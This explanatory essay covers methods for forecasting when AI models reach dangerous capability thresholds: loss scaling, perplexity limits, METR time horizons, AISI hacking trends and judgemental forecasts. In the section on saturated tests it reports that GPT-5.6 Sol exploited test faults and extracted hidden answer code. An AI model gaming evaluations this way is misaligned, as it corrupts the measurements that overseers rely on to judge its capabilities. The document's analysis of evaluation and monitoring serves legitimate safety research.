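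Low scores are also hard to measure. A model with a true success rate of 0.7% has about a 50% chance of failing all 100 tasks in a test, and a score of zero can't be placed on the line. If the model succeeds occasionally, developers can avoid this problem by using more tasks or more attempts, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

Standard tests may also partly measure which text a model was trained on. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that models score higher on a benchmark when the word frequencies in their training data resemble those in the benchmark. A developer can therefore change a score by changing the training data, even if compute stays the same. This matters particularly for biology. If a developer filters hazardous texts out of the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, the model's knowledge of pathogens will be weaker than its general ability suggests. Adding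 a large collection of laboratory manuals would have the opposite effect.

### Fine-tuning as a preview

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses the hardest case, in which all existing models score no better than chance on a test and the developer wants to know whether the next generation will do better.

They noticed that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it appear in weaker models still. They therefore fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, found the loss at which scores began to rise for each amount, and fitted a curve. Extending the curve to almost no data predicts the loss at which an ordinary model, with only a few examples in its prompt, will start to succeed.

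In an invented example, scores begin to rise at 1 unit of compute if models get 8,000 training examples, at 2 units if they get 800, and at 4 units if they get 80. Each tenfold cut in data doubles the compute needed. A model with only 8 examples in its prompt should then begin to succeed at 8 units. If the largest model the developer has trained used 4 units, this is a prediction about a model that hasn't been trained yet.

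Snell and colleagues checked their method on four tests that large public models could already do, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. They fitted the curves only to small models. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute had acquired the ability.

A fourfold increase in compute is small compared with the ten-thousandfold increase over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute used for the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the method might give at most a year's notice. That would still be enough for safeguards that take six months to build. However, the method predicts when a score will rise above chance, and a model may have to score far higher to reach a capability threshold.

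The developer also needs good examples of the dangerous task, and fine-tuning on them has to improve the model's performance. Training gpt-oss on puzzles barely improved its hacking, for example. A few hundred examples may bring out a model's partial knowledge without making it persistent enough to carry out a long attack. Fine-tuning may therefore be better for predicting what a model will know about biology than how well it will hack.

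### How well do task forecasts hold up?

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, split the forecast into two steps. They predicted how much probability a larger model would assign to the correct answers on a test, then converted this into a score with an S-shaped curve. The small models they trained for this used about 1% as much compute as the two models whose scores they wanted to predict. Their predictions were within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests and off by an average of about seven points on four others.

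Those conditions were favourable, because the same team trained the small and large models on the same data and the tests were ordinary. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined a broader set of existing results and found that scores improved predictably in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern.

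That is a poor record for a method that companies are supposed to use to decide when to start building safeguards. Forecasts for individual tests can still be good, as the results for GPT-4 show. But a developer can't assume that a curve that worked for one test, or for another company's models, will work for its own hacking or virology test. It has to check by setting aside the results of its latest models and seeing whether a curve fitted to its older models predicts them.

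### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

If loss is the one thing developers can predict, they could set their limits on loss directly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he also published company measurements of a kind that laboratories usually keep secret. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the measurements come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code that the models did not see in training.

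The middle column of the table converts each value into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
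| about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | further abilities, not yet known |

The differences look small because they apply to a single token, but they multiply over a passage. GPT-4 is about 3,000 times as likely as GPT-3.5 to produce a typical 100-token passage exactly.

Pachocki sees pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence. He says it creates abilities that are hard to predict, which prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then bring out. He argues that benchmarks go out of date, since the tests people used for GPT-2 were largely saturated by GPT-4, but that progress in pretraining will probably stay informative.

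Pachocki's main evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, The Free Press Journal reports. After the company switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. This is a fairly good comparison because the task stayed the same when the model changed. But a new model usually differs in more than its loss, and Pachocki's account doesn't separate the effect of better pretraining from that of any later training.

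Pachocki expects something similar in AI research. Simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so AI systems that search for them could bring many improvements to pretraining in quick succession, as soon as 2027. The loss of OpenAI's models already fell much faster in 2026 than before. The company attributes this mainly to its long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation, although AI helped design its latest models. He doubts that methods for monitoring AI will improve as quickly.

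He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to exceed it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The industry would then set further limits. OpenAI repeated its support for shared thresholds in its 30 November call for common standards.

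Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the post at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions, many of them favourable. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit. A METR colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure it was the right measure but thought it much better than compute, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, and a limit on loss would count those gains.

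### Nobody knew what would appear at 0.8

Pachocki concedes that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted it. OpenAI wrote the right-hand column of the table after seeing what the models could do.

His forecast for 0.68 to 0.7 has the same weakness. He expects major new abilities in that range but says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A developer can't build a filter for an ability without knowing what it is. The forecast would also be hard to prove wrong, since a much better model will almost certainly do something new.

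Developers can still use perplexity to decide when to look for new abilities, without knowing which ones will appear. They can estimate a model's perplexity before training and track it during the run. If they expect it to be well below that of any earlier model, they can plan a broad search for unfamiliar abilities, tighten security and delay internal use until the search is done.

It does require an accurate forecast of loss. In the first invented example, an error of 0.01 in one small run moved the prediction by 0.08, which is the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The accuracy OpenAI achieved with GPT-4 suggests that a careful developer can forecast loss much more accurately, at least when the training method stays the same. If AI systems start inventing new training methods, old curves will become less reliable at a time when forecasts matter more.

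### Different tokenizers, different data

Two laboratories can't simply compare their models' losses. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that models with equal ability can have very different losses if their tokenizers differ. Suppose two laboratories' models give the same overall probability to a passage of 1,000 characters, and the negative natural logarithm of that probability is 200. The first model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, which gives a loss of 0.80 per token. The second's cuts it into 200 tokens, which gives a loss of 1.00. A shared rule to stop when loss falls below 0.9 would stop the first laboratory but not the second.

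The laboratories can easily solve this part of the problem by dividing by the number of characters, which gives both of them 0.20. The problem may also affect OpenAI's own series, because the company introduced a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this change. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens and a higher loss per token, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they are.

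Differences in data are harder to deal with. Models best predict the kinds of text they have seen most, and an average over one body of text doesn't show how well they predict other kinds. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a benchmark that measures how well models predict text from 546 separate domains. OpenAI's figures are for its own code, so they may be a good guide to hacking ability but are probably a worse one for virology. Even a mixed test set can hide improvement on a dangerous subject. If laboratory protocols make up 1% of the text and a model's loss on them falls from 2.0 to 1.0, the overall loss falls by only 0.01.

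Laboratories could agree on a common test set, but they would have to keep it secret so that no company could train on it. They might also have to measure several subjects separately. Pachocki accepts that comparison is difficult, but Mint's *Explained* quotes him as saying that laboratories committed to transparency could find "transferable ways" to compare their base models. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the laboratories' scores can't be compared directly, and that researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

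Mowshowitz thinks companies should publish their figures even if outsiders can at first compare only successive models from the same company. This is reasonable, because a sudden fall in one company's loss is informative even if nobody can compare its level with a competitor's. He also asks Anthropic, which prefers capability tests, to explain any disagreement and name an alternative.

### Reasoning without a lower loss

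The most serious problem is that a model can become much more capable at the same loss. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases ability without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If so, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 would have come from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models, with the exception of GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss began to fall substantially again with GPT-5.3.

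If developers had agreed in 2023 not to train models to a lower loss than GPT-4's, OpenAI could have built almost everything up to GPT-5.2 without breaking the agreement. A company that reached such a limit today would have a strong incentive to invest in reinforcement learning instead.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The change of tokenizer could also have flattened the curve somewhat. But even if the true loss fell more than the published figures show, Pachocki's concession about reasoning still applies.

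He answers that GPT-4 could already use step-by-step reasoning productively, and that this is why OpenAI trained later models to do more of it. On this view, pretraining created the ability and later training drew it out. That may be true, but it is hard to test, because the same could be said of any ability a model gains after pretraining. It also matters little for predicting when a model will cross a threshold, because a hidden ability that nobody can yet use poses much less risk than the same ability after two years of work on bringing it out.

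A developer would therefore need a second forecast for the later stages of training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied one of these stages, reinforcement learning. They found that with a stable method, a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and they predicted the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part. The curve predicts performance on problems like those used in training, so it doesn't yet show how far the model's reasoning will carry over to other tasks, such as planning a network attack.

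### Where to put a limit

Pachocki also warns that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that models can reach. As models approach it, progress will appear to slow down, even though each small reduction in loss may bring a larger leap in ability. The floor also affects how much more compute is needed to reach a limit. Suppose, as in the first invented example, that every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above the floor. If the floor is 0.5, going from 0.8 to 0.7 takes about 65 times as much compute. If it is 0.6, the same step takes about 1,300 times as much. Better algorithms would reduce both numbers, but a company that estimates the floor wrongly could still badly misjudge how soon it will reach the limit.

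Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that the proposal doesn't define the safety milestone or settle how to measure it or who would verify it. Any limit would be partly a guess. One set at 0.7 would keep developers out of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, but some of those abilities could appear at 0.72, or at today's loss after better reasoning training.

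## Can the date of a crossing be read from trends over time?

Only a company that trains a model can forecast its loss, and the forecast applies only to that model. Outsiders, and developers who want to look further ahead, can instead plot the capabilities of the best models of past years against their release dates, draw a line through the points and extend it to the threshold.

Reading a date from a trend requires a scale that works for both weak and strong models. Most benchmarks cover too narrow a range, because every 2020 model would have scored zero on a test hard enough for a 2026 model. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring models by their time horizon. This is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how many hours the tasks take skilled humans. Most of the researchers worked at METR, which has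 continued the measurements since.

### From human working time to a curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One takes a person three seconds (picking out the shell script from four file names), and another takes eight hours (making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster). They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times.

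Models fail more often at tasks that take people longer. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to this decline:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. Suppose *h* is one hour and *β* is 0.86. The model then succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 12 minutes. It succeeds at 36% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. In the real data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

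A one-hour horizon means that the model can do half of the tasks in the set that take a person an hour, though the model may finish them in minutes. The measurement holds only for tasks like those in the set.

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues trust this doubling time more than any single model's horizon, because a set of unusually easy tasks would lengthen every model's horizon but leave the doubling time much the same.

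### One target, three dates

With a doubling time *D*, the wait until the horizon grows from *h*₀ to *h*₁ is

*D* × log₂(*h*₁ / *h*₀)

A tenfold increase in the horizon takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if it doubles every four months. But METR found several doubling times when it updated its tests in January 2026, depending on which models it included. The last column of the table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with an estimated horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, to a target of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. The target is 31 times as long, which takes about five doublings.

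| Models included | Doubling time | Wait for a tenfold increase | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 21 months | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 14 months | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | February 2027 |

A developer that set its threshold at a one-month horizon and needed six months to build safeguards would have had to start in August 2026 on the fastest trend, but could have waited until January 2028 on the slowest. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's own horizon also ran from just under 3 hours to just over 12, a range of 2.1 doublings. That uncertainty moves the date by six months on the fastest trend and less than 14 on the slowest, while the choice of the trend's starting year moves it by more than 17.

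A trend can reasonably be fitted to a long period, which includes more models, or to a short one, which is more likely to reflect how companies train models now. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on seven models. Their main forecast put the one-month horizon in mid-2029, though they noted that it could come in 2027 or even late 2026 if the recent pace continued.

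The trend from the short period has been more accurate so far. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. The three trends, extended from Opus 4.5 to Astra's release in September 2026, give 14, 24 and 49 hours. This is only a rough check, because the 40-hour figure is second-hand and METR had changed its tasks again by then.

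Changing the tasks can change the slope. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Poleg, who charts the data, reports that METR's doubling times were about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, with models up to April 2026 included.

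Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so a trend that starts with models like it includes part of this easier range and may overstate the speed of later progress. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

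A forecaster can at least avoid picking whichever period gives a convenient answer. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits a trend only to models released before a chosen date and compares the trend's predictions with later models. The paper's error bands come from resampling the models, so they don't cover uncertainty about the tasks. A reader who treats them as the full range of possible dates will be too confident.

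### AISI's hacking forecast, revised twice

AISI applied the same method to hacking, which is much closer to a capability threshold than general programming. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% horizons on self-contained tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years.

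In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above both trends.

A developer whose threshold was ten times the current horizon would have expected 27 months' notice based on the November estimate and 16 months' based on the February one. The Decoder later reported doubling times of 67 to 91 days for the same token limit, which would leave seven to ten months. Safeguards scheduled using the November estimate would then have arrived well over a year late.

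One model's result shows the size of the error more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If that horizon had doubled every eight months, it would have reached two hours in September 2027, but AISI already measured about two hours for the best models in 2026.

AISI had checked how much its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single model changed the estimate much, but a check on past models can't show whether later ones will follow the same trend, and the next two didn't.

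AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It also cautioned that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. Its record supports that caution, since it had to halve its estimate of the doubling time within three months, and models then outpaced the new estimate almost immediately.

### Forecasting a benchmark score a year ahead

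A benchmark score can't grow exponentially, because it stops at 100%. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) therefore forecast scores in two steps. They first predicted a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They based this prediction on the model's release date, as the best models' ratings had risen almost in a straight line over time. They then converted the rating into a benchmark score with the same kind of S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues had used.

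Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on 38 models with results on six benchmarks. They sorted the models by date, fitted the curves to the oldest group, predicted the next group's scores, added that group to the data and repeated the process. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores from the release date in one step. Replacing the Elo rating with a general ability score like the one Ruan and colleagues derived reduced the error to 8.2 points, but too few of the newest models had the results needed for that score. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the tests provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

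In February 2025 they made forecasts for January 2026, both for simple agent software and for the best available:

| Benchmark | Simple software | Best software | Next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real programs) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 |

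The milestones assume the best software, except on RE-Bench, where only results with little elicitation were available.

On RE-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro passed the human-expert score of 1 in November 2025, 13 months before the forecast date. The comparison isn't exact, because Google DeepMind didn't run all the tasks and may have put more work into elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, between the two forecasts and close to the higher one.

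Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because nearly all their data came from models that didn't yet reason at length before answering. Their 95% interval for expert-level performance on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033, and the actual result fell inside it. But an interval of nearly eight years is hard to plan with. A developer that wanted to be safe would have had to treat the early end as the deadline, which in February 2025 was only six months away.

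### When the tests run out of hard tasks

To measure a model's horizon, testers need tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, twice that of a model released two months earlier, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the data barely constrained the upper end of the estimate. Nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the estimate was just noisy.

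Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate, since it means paying experts to spend days on each. In January 2026 METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed humans on only five of them and had estimates for the rest. AISI had only six hacking tasks of that length, too few to measure Mythos Preview, which solved them all.

METR's original plot ended in May 2026 with Mythos, which had a time horizon of around 16 hours. Forecasters who extend METR's trend leave out models with longer horizons, as *The Customer Is the Builder* does. This keeps unreliable numbers out of the fit, but it also removes the newest models, which would be the first to show a change of pace.

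A model can also break the measurement by cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

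| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | |

The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. It isn't obvious which rule suits a forecast of dangerous capabilities. A model that breaks into the test's scoring system has shown some hacking skill, even though it hasn't shown that it can do the research task.

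METR considered none of the three numbers robust. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That was probably the best judgement available. But if testers use the trend to decide how capable a model is, they can't count that model as evidence that the trend has continued.

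In November 2026 METR published new results that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also note in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. On tasks with checkable answers, the horizon was still growing exponentially, and Faisal gives the doubling time as 3.6 months.

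Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a Newsroom America article that draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can't easily use reinforcement learning to teach a model which research direction to choose, because success is slow to confirm. If automating AI research requires such choices, the date of that crossing depends on a skill that nobody has tracked for long.

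METR has also tried a measure without a top score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI model and a human achieve the same improvement. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Of six AI models, two made real progress, with gains of 1% and 1.5%, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Such a test can keep measuring progress as long as the record can still be beaten, but six models on one contest are too few to show a trend.

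### A change of pace

Another way to deal with saturated tests is to combine many benchmarks, so that harder ones can still measure progress once models reach top scores on easier ones. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. A model counts as able if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if only able models do well on it. Nguyen and Fithian note as a drawback that points on the index have no meaning outside it, whereas a task that takes a day is easy to picture.

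METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed rests partly on this index. After 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR dated the change to October 2025 and gave an interval of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

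In an invented example, the index rises by 10 points a year and the threshold is 20 points away, so a developer expects to reach it in 24 months. If the pace doubles after six months, the model reaches the threshold 15 months from the start. Using METR's interval instead of a doubling gives a range of 12 to 20 months. A developer that didn't learn of the change until a few months after it began would by then have lost much of its lead time.

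Outsiders are likely to learn late that a trend has changed. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's data included three unreleased models that were better than any the public had seen. thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still have seen one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, had been reassured by a chart of the index in which Mythos was not far off the trend. A regulator who relies on public results may therefore keep using the old slope for months after the company knows it has changed.

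A trend can also change in a skill that few people are watching. One group of researchers measures time horizons without chain of thought, when the model writes down no reasoning for monitors to read. From data up to April 2026, they predicted a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results for Astra, released in September 2026, that agree with an AISI estimate of 30 minutes on mathematics.

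Progress could also slow down. Kwa and colleagues thought slower growth in computing power could hold the trend back, although they expected that training models for agent work, and later the automation of AI research, would probably speed it up. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the extrapolations already fail outside the tests. He writes that, on OpenAI's own figures for real research work, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. His evidence is a good reason to keep late dates in the forecast as well as early ones, because real research tasks are the ones that matter for the self-improvement threshold. However, it covers only a few months, and work inside a company varies more than a fixed set of tasks.

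### How long a task is dangerous?

These trends can give a date only once someone has decided what time horizon the threshold corresponds to. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, for example, isn't defined in hours. A risk model can supply a number, as in the earlier example where experts' estimates led to a limit of two hours and twenty minutes. The analyst then has to decide what kind of hours these are.

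The estimated date of a crossing depends on whose working time is used to measure tasks. Kwa and colleagues had people fix real problems in METR's software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A model with a horizon of ten hours in contractor time may therefore have a horizon of between 33 minutes and two hours in staff time. If horizons double every four months, that difference shifts the date by 9 to 17 months. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human sample was small and biased towards its researchers' peers. This is a strong objection to estimates of when a model crosses an absolute threshold, but it matters less for the slope of the trend, unless the bias differs between short and long tasks.

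The success rate matters just as much. Marcus calls 50% a low bar, which it is for an employer, but the rate an attacker needs depends on how many failures he can tolerate. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure 95% horizons with any confidence. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the simplest guess, that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its 99% horizon would then be 1/69 of its 50% horizon. If horizons kept doubling every four months, models would reach a given task length with 99% reliability about two years after they reached it with 50%.

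Horizons in one field also say little about another, so a trend in programming tasks can't date a crossing in biology.

A horizon is easier to use for ruling a danger out than for predicting when it will arrive. In late 2025 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and at most about 6 hours. This was on trend, and METR judged the model unlikely to automate AI research or to copy itself and survive outside its developer's control. METR could judge this without knowing the exact horizon at which either becomes possible, because a few hours was well short of it. It would be much harder to rule out these dangers for a model with a horizon of a working week.

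## How well do experts and forecasters predict a crossing?

The predicted date for a one-month time horizon varies by up to 17 months depending on which of METR's trends is extended, and nobody has a comparable trend for biology. In such cases somebody has to weigh the evidence and estimate the probability of a crossing, which is called a judgemental forecast. Risk models use similar estimates for the stages of an attack, but a forecast about a date can later be checked against what happened.

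### Questions, probabilities and scores

A forecast is only useful if everyone can agree afterwards whether it came true. People can check a forecast that OpenAI will rate a model High in biology by 31 December 2025, because OpenAI publishes its ratings, but a forecast that AI will "soon" become dangerous in biology is too vague to settle.

Even questions about company announcements can be ambiguous. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards as a precaution, a forecast cited in Forecasting AI Futures' blog post *AI and Biological Risk* still gave only a 37% chance that the company would announce a model at the third level by the end of 2025. Presumably many forecasters thought that precautionary safeguards didn't count.

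A score on a named test is harder to dispute. Google DeepMind commissioned forecasts for the tests in its 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. But outsiders can score such forecasts only if the company keeps running the same tests and publishes the results, and Google DeepMind has since retired some of its older hacking puzzles.

Forecasters should also give probabilities for several dates. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a crossing at 6% within six months, 20% within a year and 50% within two years. If a developer's safeguards take six months to build and it prepares at any probability above 5%, as in the earlier cost example, it should start now. A developer that looked only at the two-year figure would think it had plenty of time.

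Several forecasters together usually do better than one, because some of their errors cancel out. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on past questions). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. It still didn't beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about slow changes.

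Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
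| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if she reports 70%, but a worse score of 0.25 if she reports 90%.

### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey whose questions included whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with what happened. The last column shows the result of applying the Brier formula to those medians.

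| Change in OpenAI's rating | Median probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time would score. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill, especially as one year of fast progress could raise all three ratings. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April. These errors would have done little harm to a developer that starts preparing at a probability of 5%, because it would have prepared for all three changes.

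The weapons forecast was low largely because many respondents doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help. Epoch AI considers that doubt mistaken. But when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The respondents may therefore have misjudged OpenAI's caution more than what novices could do with a model's help.

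The same people did better on benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real programs) | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |

The largest error was on hacking, the subject closest to a capability threshold. Some respondents expected companies to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny. This can't fully explain the error, because the statistical forecast by Pimpale and colleagues did not account for such motives and was still only 66% for January 2026. The respondents were not sceptical about AI either, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

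### How much would a test result change the risk?

A forecast of when a model will reach a test score doesn't show how worried anyone should be when it does. Conditional forecasts address this by estimating how likely one event is if another happens first.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI will reach a certain score. She puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1.5% if it does and 0.2% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 0.33%. If she then learns that AI has reached the score, and nothing else has changed, she should raise her estimate to 1.5%.

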